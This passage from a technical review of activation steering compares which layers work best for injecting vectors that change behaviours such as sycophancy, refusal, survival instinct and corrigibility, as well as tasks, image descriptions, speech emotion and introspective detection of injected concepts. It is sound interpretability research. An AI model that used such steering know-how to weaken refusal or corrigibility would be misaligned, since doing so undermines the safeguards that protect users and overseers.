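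The score is a plain average, so a perfectly coherent reply with no trace of the concept gets 50. The best result for the evil trait was 55 in Gemma 2 2B and 60 in Llama. Steering therefore achieved little at any layer, and the location of the peak is weak evidence about the trait.

The Golden Gate Bridge is a better example of a concept that steers best at particular layers. In Gemma 2 2B, searches repeatedly found their best settings at layers 24 and 25, with scores of 53 to 59. When Robertson and colleagues restricted the search to a set of layers that excluded these two, the scores reached only 46 to 48. The better scores are still not far above 50, but the difference does not appear to be a chance result of a single search.

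The choice of judge also affects which layer comes out best. Robertson and colleagues had three judge models score the same replies from Gemma 3 27B, for 39 combinations of layer and strength per concept. All three picked the same combination for 9 of the 20 concepts, and for 4 concepts each judge picked a different one. But the judges' best scores ranked the concepts similarly. A sweep may therefore give a good idea of how well a concept can be steered but leave some doubt about exactly which layer is best.

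### Why the studies disagree

Panickssery et al. and Tan et al. each found that a single layer worked well for nearly every behaviour they tried, but Robertson et al. found that the best layer depends on the concept. The studies differ in how they set the steering strength, how they scored the output and which concepts they chose, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

Tuning the steering strength explains little of the variation in which layers work best. The search by van der Weij and colleagues and the sweeps by Hundia and colleagues both tuned the strength, and the best layers in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 were still in the middle of the network. Tuning may widen the band of effective layers by making steering work at layers where a constant multiplier was too strong or too weak.

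Multiple-choice scoring is a more plausible reason for the close agreement between behaviours. In these tests, researchers extract the vector at an answer letter and then measure which letter the model chooses. Whatever the behaviour, the model has to convert its answer into "A" or "B". If it does so at particular layers, steering could work best just before those layers for every behaviour. Some results from Tan and colleagues fit this idea. They balanced the letters in their training data, yet for many datasets steering worked better when the answer matching the behaviour had one letter rather than the other, so the letter evidently affects either the vectors or the layers that respond to them.

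Middle layers still tend to work best in free text. Hundia and colleagues repeated their sweep with open-ended questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. With vectors from the last token of example replies, the best layers in Qwen for corrigibility, hallucination and sycophancy were between 14 and 18, inside the range they had found with multiple choice. Most of the best layers in the free-text study by Robertson and colleagues are also in the middle. Multiple choice may bring the curves for different behaviours closer together, but it can't be the only reason that middle layers work.

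Requiring fluent text also ruled out some layers. Hundia and colleagues accepted a steering strength at a given layer only if more than 28 of 32 replies were at least somewhat fluent. For myopic reward in Llama, with vectors from the last token, eight layers had no acceptable strength.

A layer chosen using multiple-choice questions may also work for free text, but only for some behaviours. When Panickssery and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B at layer 13 on open-ended questions, adding the myopic-reward vector raised GPT-4's average rating from 1.65 to 4.38. Adding the refusal vector left the refusal rating at 4.62, and subtracting the vector lowered the rating only to 4.60. They did not repeat the layer sweep on free text, so steering refusal might have worked at another layer, or the vector might have been poorly suited to open-ended questions.

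The remaining difference between the studies is in the concepts they tested. The five behaviours in the study by Hundia and colleagues are a subset of the seven tested on Llama 2, and most of the datasets used by Tan and colleagues come from the same collection. The agreement among these three studies is therefore not independent evidence about behaviours in general. Robertson and colleagues tested more concepts and more varied ones, so a wider range of best layers is unsurprising.

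In Gemma 2 2B, steering towards references to Google, charts and the Golden Gate Bridge worked best at layer 24 or 25 of 26. This seems to fit the idea that topics might work best at later layers than behaviours, since a vector that points towards certain output words needs little further processing. In Gemma 3 27B, however, the best layers for these topics were 30, 29 and 34 of 62, close to the middle.

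Concepts that peak late in one model do not consistently peak late in another, as they would tend to if every concept had a characteristic depth. Rank correlations calculated from the best layers that Robertson and colleagues report are about 0.5 between Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.3 70B, near zero between the two Gemma models, and about −0.2 between Gemma 3 27B and Llama. The four concepts that peak latest in Gemma 3 27B (the professional style, hallucination, the sea and evil) all peak at layer 30 or earlier in Llama, which has 80 layers.

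These correlations are rough because they cover 20 concepts and the peaks are noisy. They suggest that differences between concepts are partly real but depend heavily on the model, and that the best layer for a concept in one model poorly predicts the best layer for it in another. A middle layer is still a sensible place to start, but for concepts with narrow peaks, a single layer taken from another study is likely to be a bad choice.

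### What a same-layer sweep leaves open

All these sweeps change the vector and the injection point together, and the open-ended results of Hundia and colleagues show how much can depend on the vector. They built vectors in three ways while keeping the model, behaviours, candidate layers and strengths, and judge the same. For survival instinct in Qwen, the best layer raised the score from 0.41 to 0.99, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the vector came from activations just before the reply began, after an instruction to show the behaviour or its opposite. When the vector came from activations averaged over the tokens of example replies, the best layer raised the score only from 0.39 to 0.45, which on its own would suggest that the behaviour cannot be steered at any layer.

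The layers could evidently support the behaviour, and the problem was the first set of vectors. Poor vectors could also explain the weak results below the band, since the layer-13 vector from Panickssery and colleagues worked well at some earlier layers.

Some sweeps leave out the early layers, so they provide no evidence about early injection. Hundia and colleagues tested only layers 10 to 31 because earlier and later layers had steered poorly in previous work. This range excludes almost the first third of Llama 3.1 8B, and roughly the first and last quarters of Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers. The previous work they cite includes the Llama 2 sweep, which used early vectors at early layers, so its poor results there may reflect the vectors rather than the layers. The lowest best layer in their Llama and Qwen curves is 11, one layer above the bottom of the range, so the band may begin below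 layer 10.

Studies that did include the early layers support the narrower claim that vectors extracted and injected at early layers seldom steer behaviour well. Van der Weij and colleagues tested layers 0 and 5 at fourteen strengths and still got better results at layers 10 and 15. Robertson and colleagues searched every layer and found only one concept, the professional style, with its best setting in the first quarter of a model.

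Van der Weij and colleagues tried to weaken Llama 2's ability to predict computer code by subtracting an average activation for code and adding one for ordinary text. This worked at most layers, but at layer 0 it made the model better at predicting code. A vector that was just too weak would have done nothing, so either the layer-0 vector represented something other than coding ability or later layers reversed its effect.

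## Layer sweeps for tasks, images, speech and injected concepts

For most behaviours and personality traits, steering works best near the middle of the network. The effective layers can be much earlier or later for other targets, such as the task a model performs or what it recognises in an image. They also depend on which tokens receive the vector and how researchers define success.

### Vectors that make a model perform a task

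A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", it outputs "Yellow". In 2023, two groups showed that a single vector can encode much of what the model infers from such examples.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, first tested this in GPT-J, a 28-layer model. They averaged the last-token activations at one layer over many prompts of antonym examples, then added this average at the same layer to a prompt with one word and no examples. At layer 12, the model produced the right antonym 24 per cent of the time.

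To get a better vector, Todd and colleagues looked for the attention heads that carry information about the task. Each attention block consists of several heads that work independently. They shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer showed a consistent task. Then they replaced one head's output at a time with its average output on intact prompts, and measured how far this restored the correct answer. The most effective heads were mostly in the early and middle layers. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs, with ten heads in GPT-J and more in larger models.

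Todd and colleagues added a function vector at each layer in turn, always at the last token of the prompt. A function vector combines the outputs of attention heads from several layers, so it has no single extraction layer, and only the injection layer changed during the sweep. This avoids the main weakness of same-layer sweeps, in which the extraction layer changes too. Across tasks such as translating words into French and naming capital cities, the vector worked at early and middle layers, but its effect fell sharply to almost nothing at late ones. At about a third of the model's depth, it raised average accuracy without examples from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent in GPT-J and from 8 to 84 per cent in Llama 2 70B. These figures cover only questions that the model answered correctly when given ten examples.

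Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers computation in the layers that follow. If it directly raised the scores of suitable output words, it should work about as well at the last layers. The antonym task also supports their conclusion, because no constant shift could turn "big" into "small" and also "small" into "big". When they built a vector that favoured the same top 100 output words as the antonym function vector, it produced the right antonym only 4.8 per cent of the time, compared with 48.2 per cent for the original.

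Todd and colleagues used the same vector at every layer, and it is usually smaller relative to the activations at late layers. Those layers may therefore still respond to a stronger vector. The steep drop is better evidence that the direct route to the output contributes little.

Some vectors work best at late layers and do little at early ones. Todd and colleagues contrast their results with one such case, the word arithmetic that Merullo and colleagues described the same year, in which adding a vector changes one word into a related one.

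The best layer for injecting a function vector can come long before the logit lens can read the model's answer. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that, in an instruction-tuned Llama model, the best injection layer for naming capital cities was 5.2 on average, but the answer first became readable at layer 30. For past tenses, the two layers were 13.8 and 24, so in both tasks, injecting the vector where the answer becomes readable would be far too late.

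### Replacing an activation instead of adding to it

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, gave a model some examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum →", and recorded the activation at the final arrow, which they call a task vector. They then ran the model on a new query without examples and replaced the activation at its arrow with the task vector, at the same layer. At the best layer, this preserved about 80 to 90 per cent of the models' accuracy with examples, averaged over 18 tasks.

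Replacement doesn't require choosing a steering strength, because the recorded activation already has a normal length for its layer. Accuracy still peaked at an intermediate layer, so insufficient strength cannot explain why late replacement works less well. At too early a layer, the examples have probably not yet shaped the activation at the arrow. At too late a layer, that activation may already contain an answer for "Plum", and few layers remain to process the new query.

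The peak was at a similar layer number in LLaMA models with 32, 40 and 60 layers, so its relative depth was lower in the larger models. Relative depth is therefore not always a better guide than layer number when applying a layer choice from one model to another.

Later work found that these profiles do not hold for language models in general. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of vector on 11 word tasks in up to 36 models from 14 families. They tried every layer and compared the best result with the model's accuracy when given five examples. With default settings, function vectors reached half that accuracy in 47 per cent of model-task pairs. Searching over the number of heads and the steering strength raised this to 76 per cent. Task vectors reached half that accuracy in 69 per cent of pairs.

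In the remaining combinations, no layer was good enough. Where the vectors worked, the best layers varied widely between models and tasks. Task vectors often scored high at their best layer but low on average across layers, so their results depend heavily on the choice of layer.

Some failures were due to the vector. In Mistral 7B v0.3, the function vector for capital cities did not work until it included 128 heads, about a tenth of the total, and it kept improving up to 512. A sweep with a vector made from ten or twenty heads would have suggested that steering towards this task fails at every layer of the model. Da Silva and colleagues found no clear pattern in architecture that explained the variation between models. Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, improved function vector results on average but worsened task vector results.

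### Image tokens that later layers stop reading

In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) steered LLaVA-Next 7B's descriptions of pictures. The model converts a picture into image tokens and passes them through a 32-layer language model together with the text. For each of 50 random pairs of image classes, they computed the difference in mean activations at the image tokens. They then added this vector at every image token, at the layer it came from. When they steered a picture of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described a picnic, which kept the outdoor setting.

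A judge model scored each reply for coherence and for how far it had moved towards the target class. Steering was more effective at earlier layers. To find out why, Rajaram and colleagues ran the model on pictures without steering and set the residual stream at all image tokens to zero at one layer. This ruined the description at early layers but barely affected its coherence after layer 12.

The model predicts each word of its reply from the residual stream at the latest text token, so a vector added at an image token can affect the reply only if attention in a later layer copies information from that token to the text tokens. Once the text tokens no longer attend to the image tokens, a vector added there has no effect on the reply, whatever its direction or size. An effective band can therefore end because later layers no longer attend to the positions that receive the vector, even if those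 layers could still use the same concept at another position.

This cannot explain the upper edge of the band for behaviours in Llama 2, because Panickssery and colleagues also injected their vectors at the tokens from which the model predicts its next word. Those vectors always had a direct route to the output.

Rajaram and colleagues scored the ablated descriptions for coherence but not accuracy, which leaves a gap in the evidence for the explanation. A model can describe a picture fluently even after losing some of its details, so layers after 12 may use more information from the image tokens than the result suggests. A smaller relative dose may also contribute to the weaker steering, since they compared injections of the same size at different depths. The image tokens do keep their content, however, since probes could identify the picture's class from them throughout the model.

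The vector also has to match the type of token it is added to. Vectors that Rajaram and colleagues built from text for the same classes did no better than random vectors when added to the image tokens.

### Emotion in synthetic speech

In a speech model, an early injection may compete with the model's input. *CoCoEmo* (2026) steered the emotion of speech from IndexTTS2, a text-to-speech model, one layer at a time at a fixed strength. A classifier estimated the probability that the speech expressed the target emotion. This probability was highest when steering at early and middle layers, notably layers 6 and 8. Steering at layer 0 made the speech very hard to understand.

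IndexTTS2 also takes emotion information as input, and *CoCoEmo* suggests that this input can override changes at the shallowest layers. If so, later processing would be removing the vector. But the damage at layer 0 could also mean that the vector was too strong there, and a sweep at one strength cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

Layer results for other speech models are scarce. Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, steered Moshi, a model that listens and speaks at the same time, by adding vectors at layers 0, 8 and 24 together. In preliminary tests, this had worked better than concentrating the injection at specific layers. The main experiments therefore do not show which of the three layers matters most. A probe distinguished five emotional states with 47 per cent accuracy at layer 0 and 60 per cent at layer 8; guessing would give 20 per cent.

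### Noticing an injected concept and naming it

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) used steering to test whether models can report on their own internal states. The prompt told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" into its activations, and asked whether it noticed one and what the thought was about. To make a vector for a word, Lindsey recorded the activation just before the model replied to "Tell me about {word}" and subtracted the average activation for other words. The injection started shortly before the question and continued throughout the reply.

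The layer sweep used 50 concepts at strength 2. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent and the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, then identified the concept correctly. The order matters because a steered model tends to talk about the concept anyway, and could then work out from its own words that something had happened.

In Claude Opus 4.1, the success rate peaked at roughly 20 per cent, about two thirds of the way through the model. That is only about ten successes out of 50 concepts, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain. The model produced no false positives in 100 trials without an injection. In other Claude models, the success rate usually peaked in the second half of the layers, often less sharply.

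At even later layers, the model sometimes mentioned the injected concept without reporting an injection, or reported the injection only after mentioning the concept. In one reply it denied noticing anything, wrote that its mental state "feels like my typical amphitheaters", and then said this was odd. This reply would have counted as successful steering in a sweep that measured only mentions of the concept.

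Lindsey used the same layer to compute each vector and to inject it, and therefore calls the layer profile "a statement both about where concepts are represented and how they are processed". Another experiment in the same paper suggests that processing matters. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's earlier reply and asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. The model normally called the word an accident, but it was more likely to accept the word as intended if Lindsey had injected the "bread" vector into the activations before it. In Opus 4 and 4.1, this worked best at an earlier layer than the one where the models detected injected thoughts.

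*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested detection and naming of 500 injected concepts separately in Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. For detection, it measured how often the model reported an injection, whether or not it named the right concept. For naming, it started the model's reply with a statement that there was an injected thought and had the model complete the reply with the concept. Detection was highest when the vector was injected at middle layers, whereas naming kept improving towards late layers.

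This difference arises because the two answers need different amounts of processing. A vector for "bread" can directly raise the score of the word "bread", even close to the output. To report an injection, the model has to turn an unusual activation into the answer "yes", which takes further layers. The MLP block at layer 45 is especially important for this. When the injection was at layer 37, replacing that block's output with its average from unsteered runs reduced detection from 39 to 24 per cent. An injection after layer 45 comes too late to affect this block. Other parts of the model must also contribute, since some detection remained without the block.

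Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found a similar separation in one of two larger models. They injected 821 concepts at layers from 20 to 90. In Qwen3-235B, detection peaked at 54 per cent at layer 30, while correct naming peaked at 14 per cent at layer 70. In Llama 3.1 405B, both peaked at layer 30. When Qwen reported an injection but named a specific wrong concept, that concept was "apple" three quarters of the time, which suggests that the model could detect an injection without identifying the concept.

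The layer-70 result is less certain because Lederman and Mahowald excluded incoherent replies from the detection rates, and Qwen's replies became much less coherent when the vector was injected at layers 65 to 75. A peak in this region may depend both on how well the model could name concepts and on which replies remained after the exclusion.

Detection rates can also be high because steering makes the model more inclined to say yes. Lederman and Mahowald asked the steered model whether a different model had received an injection, and at many layers it said yes as often as when asked about itself. The evidence for detection was stronger at layer 30 of Qwen. At the highest strength there, the model claimed to feel that it had hands in 29 per cent of replies, but it reported an injected thought more often. A model's final answers can also understate detection. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel,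 Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found signs of detection inside a Qwen model that weakened in the last layers.

The best layer moves even further if the model only has to identify where the vector was injected. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) injected the vector at one of several positions in the text and tested whether the model could pick the right one. The table compares the best injection layers for these measures of success.

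| Model | Layers | What counts as success | Best layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | not public | Reports the injection, then names the concept | not public | about 0.67 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | Reports the injection and names the concept | 37 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-235B | 94 | Reports the injection | 30 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-235B | 94 | Reports the injection and names the concept | 70 | 0.74 |
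| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | Either measure | 30 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | Picks the injected position | 3 | 0.08 |

The studies also differ in their prompts and strengths, so the table isolates the effect of the success measure only within Qwen3-235B. A very early layer may work best in Qwen3-4B because attention has to carry the evidence from the injected position to the token where the model answers, as it does with image tokens, and an injection at layer 3 leaves almost the whole network for this. The best strength was 3, measured relative to the length of the original activation. A change that large at every token would probably make a reply incoherent, but here it affected only the position that the model had to find.

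## Adding a vector extracted at one layer to another layer

In Llama 2 7B Chat, Panickssery and colleagues extracted vectors at layer 13, the best layer in their sweep, and added them at earlier and later layers.

The vectors extracted at layer 13 still changed the model's behaviour when added at other layers, and they had a larger effect at some earlier layers than at layer 13. The effect dropped steeply around layer 17. Panickssery and colleagues conclude that the direction is "not layer-specific but rather a general representation of the target behavior". They suggest, more tentatively, that the effect drops because the model has by then already used the relevant information for further processing.

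### What success at earlier layers shows

The results at earlier layers are weak evidence for a general representation. Since the residual stream carries a vector forward, an injection at layer 8 is also, roughly, an injection at layer 13. The vector could pass through layers 9 to 13 without affecting their outputs and still affect later layers. Success at layer 8 therefore doesn't show that the model represents sycophancy there, along this direction or any other. When Panickssery and colleagues plotted activations for refusing and non-refusing answers in the same model, the two groups separated visibly only from layer 10 on. The early results do show that the layers in between leave enough of the vector intact for steering to work.

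Success at the layers just after 13 is better evidence. A vector injected at layer 15 can affect only the layers after it, so those layers must be responding to a direction extracted two layers before the injection. This supports the claim that a few layers share a direction, which is narrower than the claim that the representation is general.

The larger effect at some earlier layers could also be due to the vector's size relative to the residual stream, since the multiplier was constant. If Llama 2's residual stream grows by about 4.5 per cent per layer, as GPT-2 XL's does, the layer-13 vector is 25 per cent larger relative to the stream at layer 8 than at layer 13. That might be enough to explain a modest advantage. The plots also include only the behaviours' own vectors, so they don't show how much effect a random vector of the same length would have had at the early layers.

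### Why the effect drops around layer 17

Dose does not explain the drop well, because at the same growth rate the relative change would be only 16 per cent smaller at layer 17 than at layer 13, and it would shrink gradually.

Drift is also a poor explanation. In the same-layer sweep, vectors extracted and added at later layers did worse than those from around layer 13, but they should have worked well if the only problem were that the direction had changed after layer 13. The directions also change more slowly in the second half of the model than in the first.

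The suggestion that the model has already used the information is therefore the most plausible of the three, although on a multiple-choice question this may only mean that the choice of letter is fixed by then. With free text, the drop could occur at another layer. A more direct test would remove the behaviour's direction from the stream after layer 17. The answers should stay the same if the model no longer uses the information. Rajaram and colleagues ran a test of this kind on image tokens, as described earlier, but the Llama 2 experiment did not include one.

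### Later vectors added at early layers

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) provides a comparison at equal dose, although its subject is whether steering recreates the activation a model would naturally have when performing a task. The study injected function vectors at layer 7 of Qwen2.5-7B and layer 8 of Llama 3.1 8B. If the attention head labels follow the usual order of layer and then head, the vectors came from heads in later layers, 16 to 18 in Qwen and 13 in Llama.

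Each prompt contained ten examples of a task with the answers shuffled, so the examples no longer demonstrated the task. Qwen's task was to put verbs into the past tense, and Llama's was to translate English into Spanish. As a reference, Shih and colleagues took the last token's activations from a run with correct examples and substituted them at the injection layer and every later layer. This made the model choose the right answer on all 64 test prompts. The table shows the effect of adding one vector at one layer, as a share of that reference effect. All vectors in a column have the same length.

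| Vector added at the last token | Qwen, layer 7 | Llama, layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector from later heads | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Average difference between correct and shuffled runs at the injection layer | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Function vector for another task | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Random vector | 0.18 | −0.32 |

In Llama, injecting the vector from layer 13 at layer 8 restored most of the effect, whereas layer 8's own difference in means did almost nothing. Testing only layer 8's own vector would therefore have wrongly suggested that layer 8 is a bad place to inject, when the problem was the vector. However, the function vector contains only the output of a selected head, and that selection may matter as much as the layer. In Qwen, the layer's own vector worked about as well as the one from the other layer, but so did a vector for a different task, so the model was responding to something less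 specific than the past tense.

The injected function vectors were 77 times as long as the typical difference between the correct and shuffled runs in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. When Shih and colleagues shrank them to the length of that difference, the effect fell to 0.007 in Qwen and 0.017 in Llama. They conclude that successful steering need not recreate the activation the model would naturally have at that layer. Part of the gap in size probably comes from comparing a vector extracted at one layer with the natural difference at another. That difference is small at layers 7 and 8 because the heads that carry the task have not yet run.

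The same study also tested whether an early injection works because the stream delivers it to later layers. Shih and colleagues added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted the same vector further on. In the simplified model of layers that each read one direction, adding $v$ at layer $m$ and subtracting it at layer $n$ leaves only the contribution of the layers in between:

$$E(m,v) - E(n,v) = \alpha \sum_{k=m+1}^{n} w_k\,(r_k \cdot v)$$

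The subtraction removed the task-specific effect in all fourteen cases (seven vectors per model, from four word tasks) unless it came late. Much of the effect remained only when the subtraction came at layers 22 to 24 or later in Qwen, which has 28 layers, and at layers 18 to 25 or later in Llama, which has 32. The vector evidently had to stay in the residual stream for most of the network, which suggests that the early layers did not quickly turn it into a lasting representation of the task.

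This supports the delivery explanation for function vectors, though it doesn't show how the later layers use the vector. The explanation may not hold for the Llama 2 behaviour vectors, which were about as long as the contrasts in the data. The same test would be easy to run on them, by adding a layer-13 vector at layer 8 and subtracting it at layer 13. If the effect vanished, the vector would have worked at layer 8 only because it was carried forward to layer 13.

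### How few transfer experiments there are

Few published experiments extract a vector at one layer and inject it at another layer of the same model. No study appears to report results for every pair of extraction and injection layers. Ye and colleagues came close by searching over both layers, but they published only the best score.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) contains a grid of this shape, but for probes transferred between models. It learns an alignment between a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and one with 14 billion, then uses it to transfer probes for five safety concepts from the smaller model to the larger. The scores are AUROC values, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

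| Source layer in the 7B model | Target layer 12 | Layer 24 | Layer 36 | Layer 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.815 | 0.872 | 0.850 | 0.633 |
| 14 | 0.838 | 0.929 | 0.914 | 0.858 |
| 21 | 0.821 | 0.916 | 0.911 | 0.855 |

The layer-7 probes did worst at every target layer, so their low scores were partly due to the source layer. The target layer also mattered, since probes from all three sources did worse at layer 48 than at layers 24 and 36. If these two effects simply added up, the layer-7 probes would score about 0.72 at layer 48. They scored 0.633, which suggests that this pair of layers is also badly matched. A grid of steering effects would let us separate the effects of source, target and pairing in the same way, but a single row or the diagonal would not. The probe results can't replace that grid, since successful probing doesn't guarantee successful steering.

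### Translating a vector from one layer to another

If a concept's direction drifts, a layer-13 vector may fail at layer 20 because layer 20 represents the concept in different coordinates. A possible remedy is to learn a linear map between the two layers and apply it to the vector before the injection. In 2023, Din and colleagues fitted maps of this kind by linear regression, in order to approximate a later layer's activations without running the layers in between. The researcher records the activations of the same tokens at both layers and looks for the matrix $M$ and offset $b$ that best satisfy

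$$h_{20} \approx M h_{13} + b$$

A steering vector is a difference between activations, so the offset cancels when the map is applied to it:

$$\big[M(h+v)+b\big] - \big[Mh+b\big] = Mv$$

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* uses this rule to move steering vectors between models, and a different rule for probes. A probe with direction $w$ scores an activation as $w \cdot h_{13}$. Using it at layer 20 requires a reverse map $N$ from layer 20 to layer 13. Since $w \cdot (N h_{20}) = (N^{\top} w) \cdot h_{20}$, the new probe direction is $N^{\top}w$. This generally differs from $Mw$, but the two rules agree if the map only rotates or reflects the vectors.

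*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) provides another source of such maps. The tuned lens maps each layer's activations to the coordinates of the last layer, and is trained so that the output matrix gives predictions close to the model's own. A map trained for one layer usually worked at nearby layers with only a modest loss, which suggests that neighbouring layers use similar coordinates.

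Because all these maps lead to the same place, a researcher could chain one with the inverse of another. If the map for layer $l$ sends $h$ to $h + W_l h + b_l$, a layer-13 vector becomes

$$v' = (I + W_{20})^{-1}(I + W_{13})\,v_{13}$$

*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) uses the maps and their inverses to make the coordinates of different layers more similar, but it does this to train sparse autoencoders, not to steer models. The tuned lens may not suit steering well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, argues that the lens is designed to reveal what the model will probably predict and may obscure the steps by which it gets there. If so, a chained map could lose the part of a vector that the remaining layers would have acted on.

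Nobody appears to have tested whether a learned map improves the transfer of a difference-in-means vector between layers of one model, but learned maps have worked between models. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) learned maps from smaller models to larger ones and found that steering vectors kept their meaning when mapped. For example, a "dogs" vector from Gemma 2B made Gemma 9B bring dogs into a passage about religion.

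*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) used pictures of neutral faces to learn maps that translate emotion vectors from one model to another. The translated vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.64 to 0.72 with the target model's own vectors and restored steering in both directions. In four model pairings, flipping the vector's sign still reversed the effect when the similarity was only 0.39 to 0.49, so a translated vector may not have to match the target's own vector closely. The controls included random orthogonal maps, which preserve a vector's length but not its relation to the target model.

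The closest test within one model uses the Jacobian lens, which gives a direction for each word at every layer. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), which builds on the original work on the lens, reports that edits along these directions have strong effects only in a continuous band of middle layers. The band persists even though each layer has its own computed direction, which is some evidence that drift in directions between layers is not the only reason for effective bands. However, the averaged Jacobian may be a poor translation outside the band. The lens also computes each direction with the rule for probes, $J^{\top}u$, where $u$ is the word's output direction. This gives the direction that raises the word's logit most for its length, not the direction that later turns into $u$.

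In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, Ayyub and Strand use the Jacobian between two layers to find new steering vectors rather than to translate existing ones. They steer with the directions at the first layer that have the largest effect at the second.

Even a perfect map between layers would add little for a difference-in-means vector. If $h_{20} = Mh_{13} + b$ held exactly, $Mv_{13}$ would equal the difference in means at layer 20, which the researcher could compute directly from the same examples. A map is more useful for a vector that is hard to extract again, such as a trained one. Mapping a vector to an earlier layer may also fail to recover the concept. If the model has not yet computed the concept at layer 5, a map from layer 13 to layer 5 can only return whatever at layer 5 correlates with it.

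### A grid that would separate the explanations

The missing experiment is to extract a vector at each of several layers and inject each vector at all of those layers. The simplest comparisons would be between vectors injected at the same layer, because vectors of equal length are then equally large relative to the residual stream. The researcher would first have to scale the vectors to equal length, since raw lengths can vary greatly across layers (more than 100-fold in the experiments of Kocielnik and colleagues).

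The fixed-fraction scaling and random-vector controls that Wang and colleagues use would suit comparisons between injection layers in the grid. Each pair of extraction and injection layers would still need to be tested at several strengths, because an early injection usually shrinks relative to the residual stream by the time it reaches later layers.

Kuli scales vectors by each layer's median stream length to make a given strength comparable across layers, but the published code also multiplies them by a factor that falls with depth. At the default strength of 0.30, the injection is 30 per cent of the median length at layer 0, 22 per cent at layer 8 and 7 per cent at layer 24.

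With dose under control and fluency included in the score, different patterns would point to different explanations:

| Pattern in the grid | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| At a given injection layer, vectors from many layers work about equally well | The later layers respond to something these vectors share |
| Vectors work only at or near their own extraction layer | The direction drifts, and translated vectors should work further away |
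| Early vectors fail everywhere, but later vectors work when injected early | The early vectors are poor, and the early layers are usable |
| A vector works at its own layer but fails at earlier ones | The layers in between remove or distort it |
| Past a certain injection layer, every vector fails, including translated ones | Too few layers remain that use the information |

The grid doesn't have to take much compute. Taking every fourth layer of a 32-layer model gives 64 pairs of extraction and injection layers. Testing each pair at four strengths takes 256 steered runs per behaviour, a little over twice as many as Hundia and colleagues needed for an ordinary sweep.

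In Llama 2 7B, Panickssery and colleagues have tested vectors at the layers they were extracted from, and the layer 13 vector at other layers. The most informative missing experiment is to inject vectors from layer 18 onwards at layers 8 to 13. If those vectors steer well there, their weak results at their own layers are due to the injection layer. If they also fail there, either the vectors are poor or the earlier layers alter them as they pass through.

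## How much a concept's direction changes from layer to layer

Panickssery and colleagues compared the myopic-reward vectors from different layers of Llama 2 7B and 13B. The vectors became less similar as the layers got further apart, but similarity fell more slowly in the second half of the model. They suggest that once the model has extracted the information needed to describe an abstract concept, the representation "converges" and changes less in later layers.

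Simple arithmetic could produce the same pattern. Because every layer adds to the residual stream, an exact sum links the differences in means at two layers:

$$v_{20} = v_{13} + d_{14} + d_{15} + \dots + d_{20}$$

In a model with residual connections, a concept's difference-in-means vector after a layer is the vector before that layer plus the difference in means of what the layer adds. Suppose the vector has length 10 and the next layer adds a perpendicular contribution of length 5. The cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is 10 / √125, or 0.89. If the vector has grown to length 40, the same contribution leaves a similarity of 0.99. The direction can therefore change more slowly at later layers just because the vector is longer, even if those layers add as much to it as earlier ones did.

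The faster change in the first half is also hard to interpret. Behaviours become visible in Llama 2's activations only about a third of the way through the model, so a "myopic reward" vector from an earlier layer may contain little about myopic reward. Its similarity to later vectors would then be low because the concept was missing, not because its direction changed. The published comparison also covers only one of the seven behaviours.

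### What a cosine of 0.3 means in 4,096 dimensions

Interpreting these similarities requires a chance level, which is easy to work out. Take two random vectors of length 1 and choose the axes so that the first vector lies along the first axis. The cosine similarity is then just the first component of the second vector. That vector's 4,096 squared components add up to 1 and are equal on average, so each averages 1/4,096. The typical size of one component, and so of a chance cosine, is

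$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{4096}} = \frac{1}{64} \approx 0.016.$$

A cosine of 0.3 is about 19 times this, but the angle between the vectors is still about 73 degrees. Only 0.3², or 9 per cent, of one vector's squared length lies along the other, and the rest is perpendicular to it.

The calculation assumes that every direction is equally likely, but real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Vectors for two unrelated concepts in the same model may well have a similarity above 0.016, so the similarity between such vectors would be a stricter baseline. Even if a concept's direction never changed, its measured similarity between layers would be below 1, because each layer's vector is estimated from a limited number of examples.

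### Drift in 29 models

Henry measured both drift and estimation error in far more models. The second version of *Geometric Evolution Maps* (August 2026) covers 17 concepts, including sentiment, deception and urgency, in 29 base models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, for a total of 493 combinations of concept and model. For nearly every concept, Henry used 250 pairs of paragraphs, where both paragraphs in a pair were on the same topic but only one expressed the concept, and computed the difference in means at the last token.

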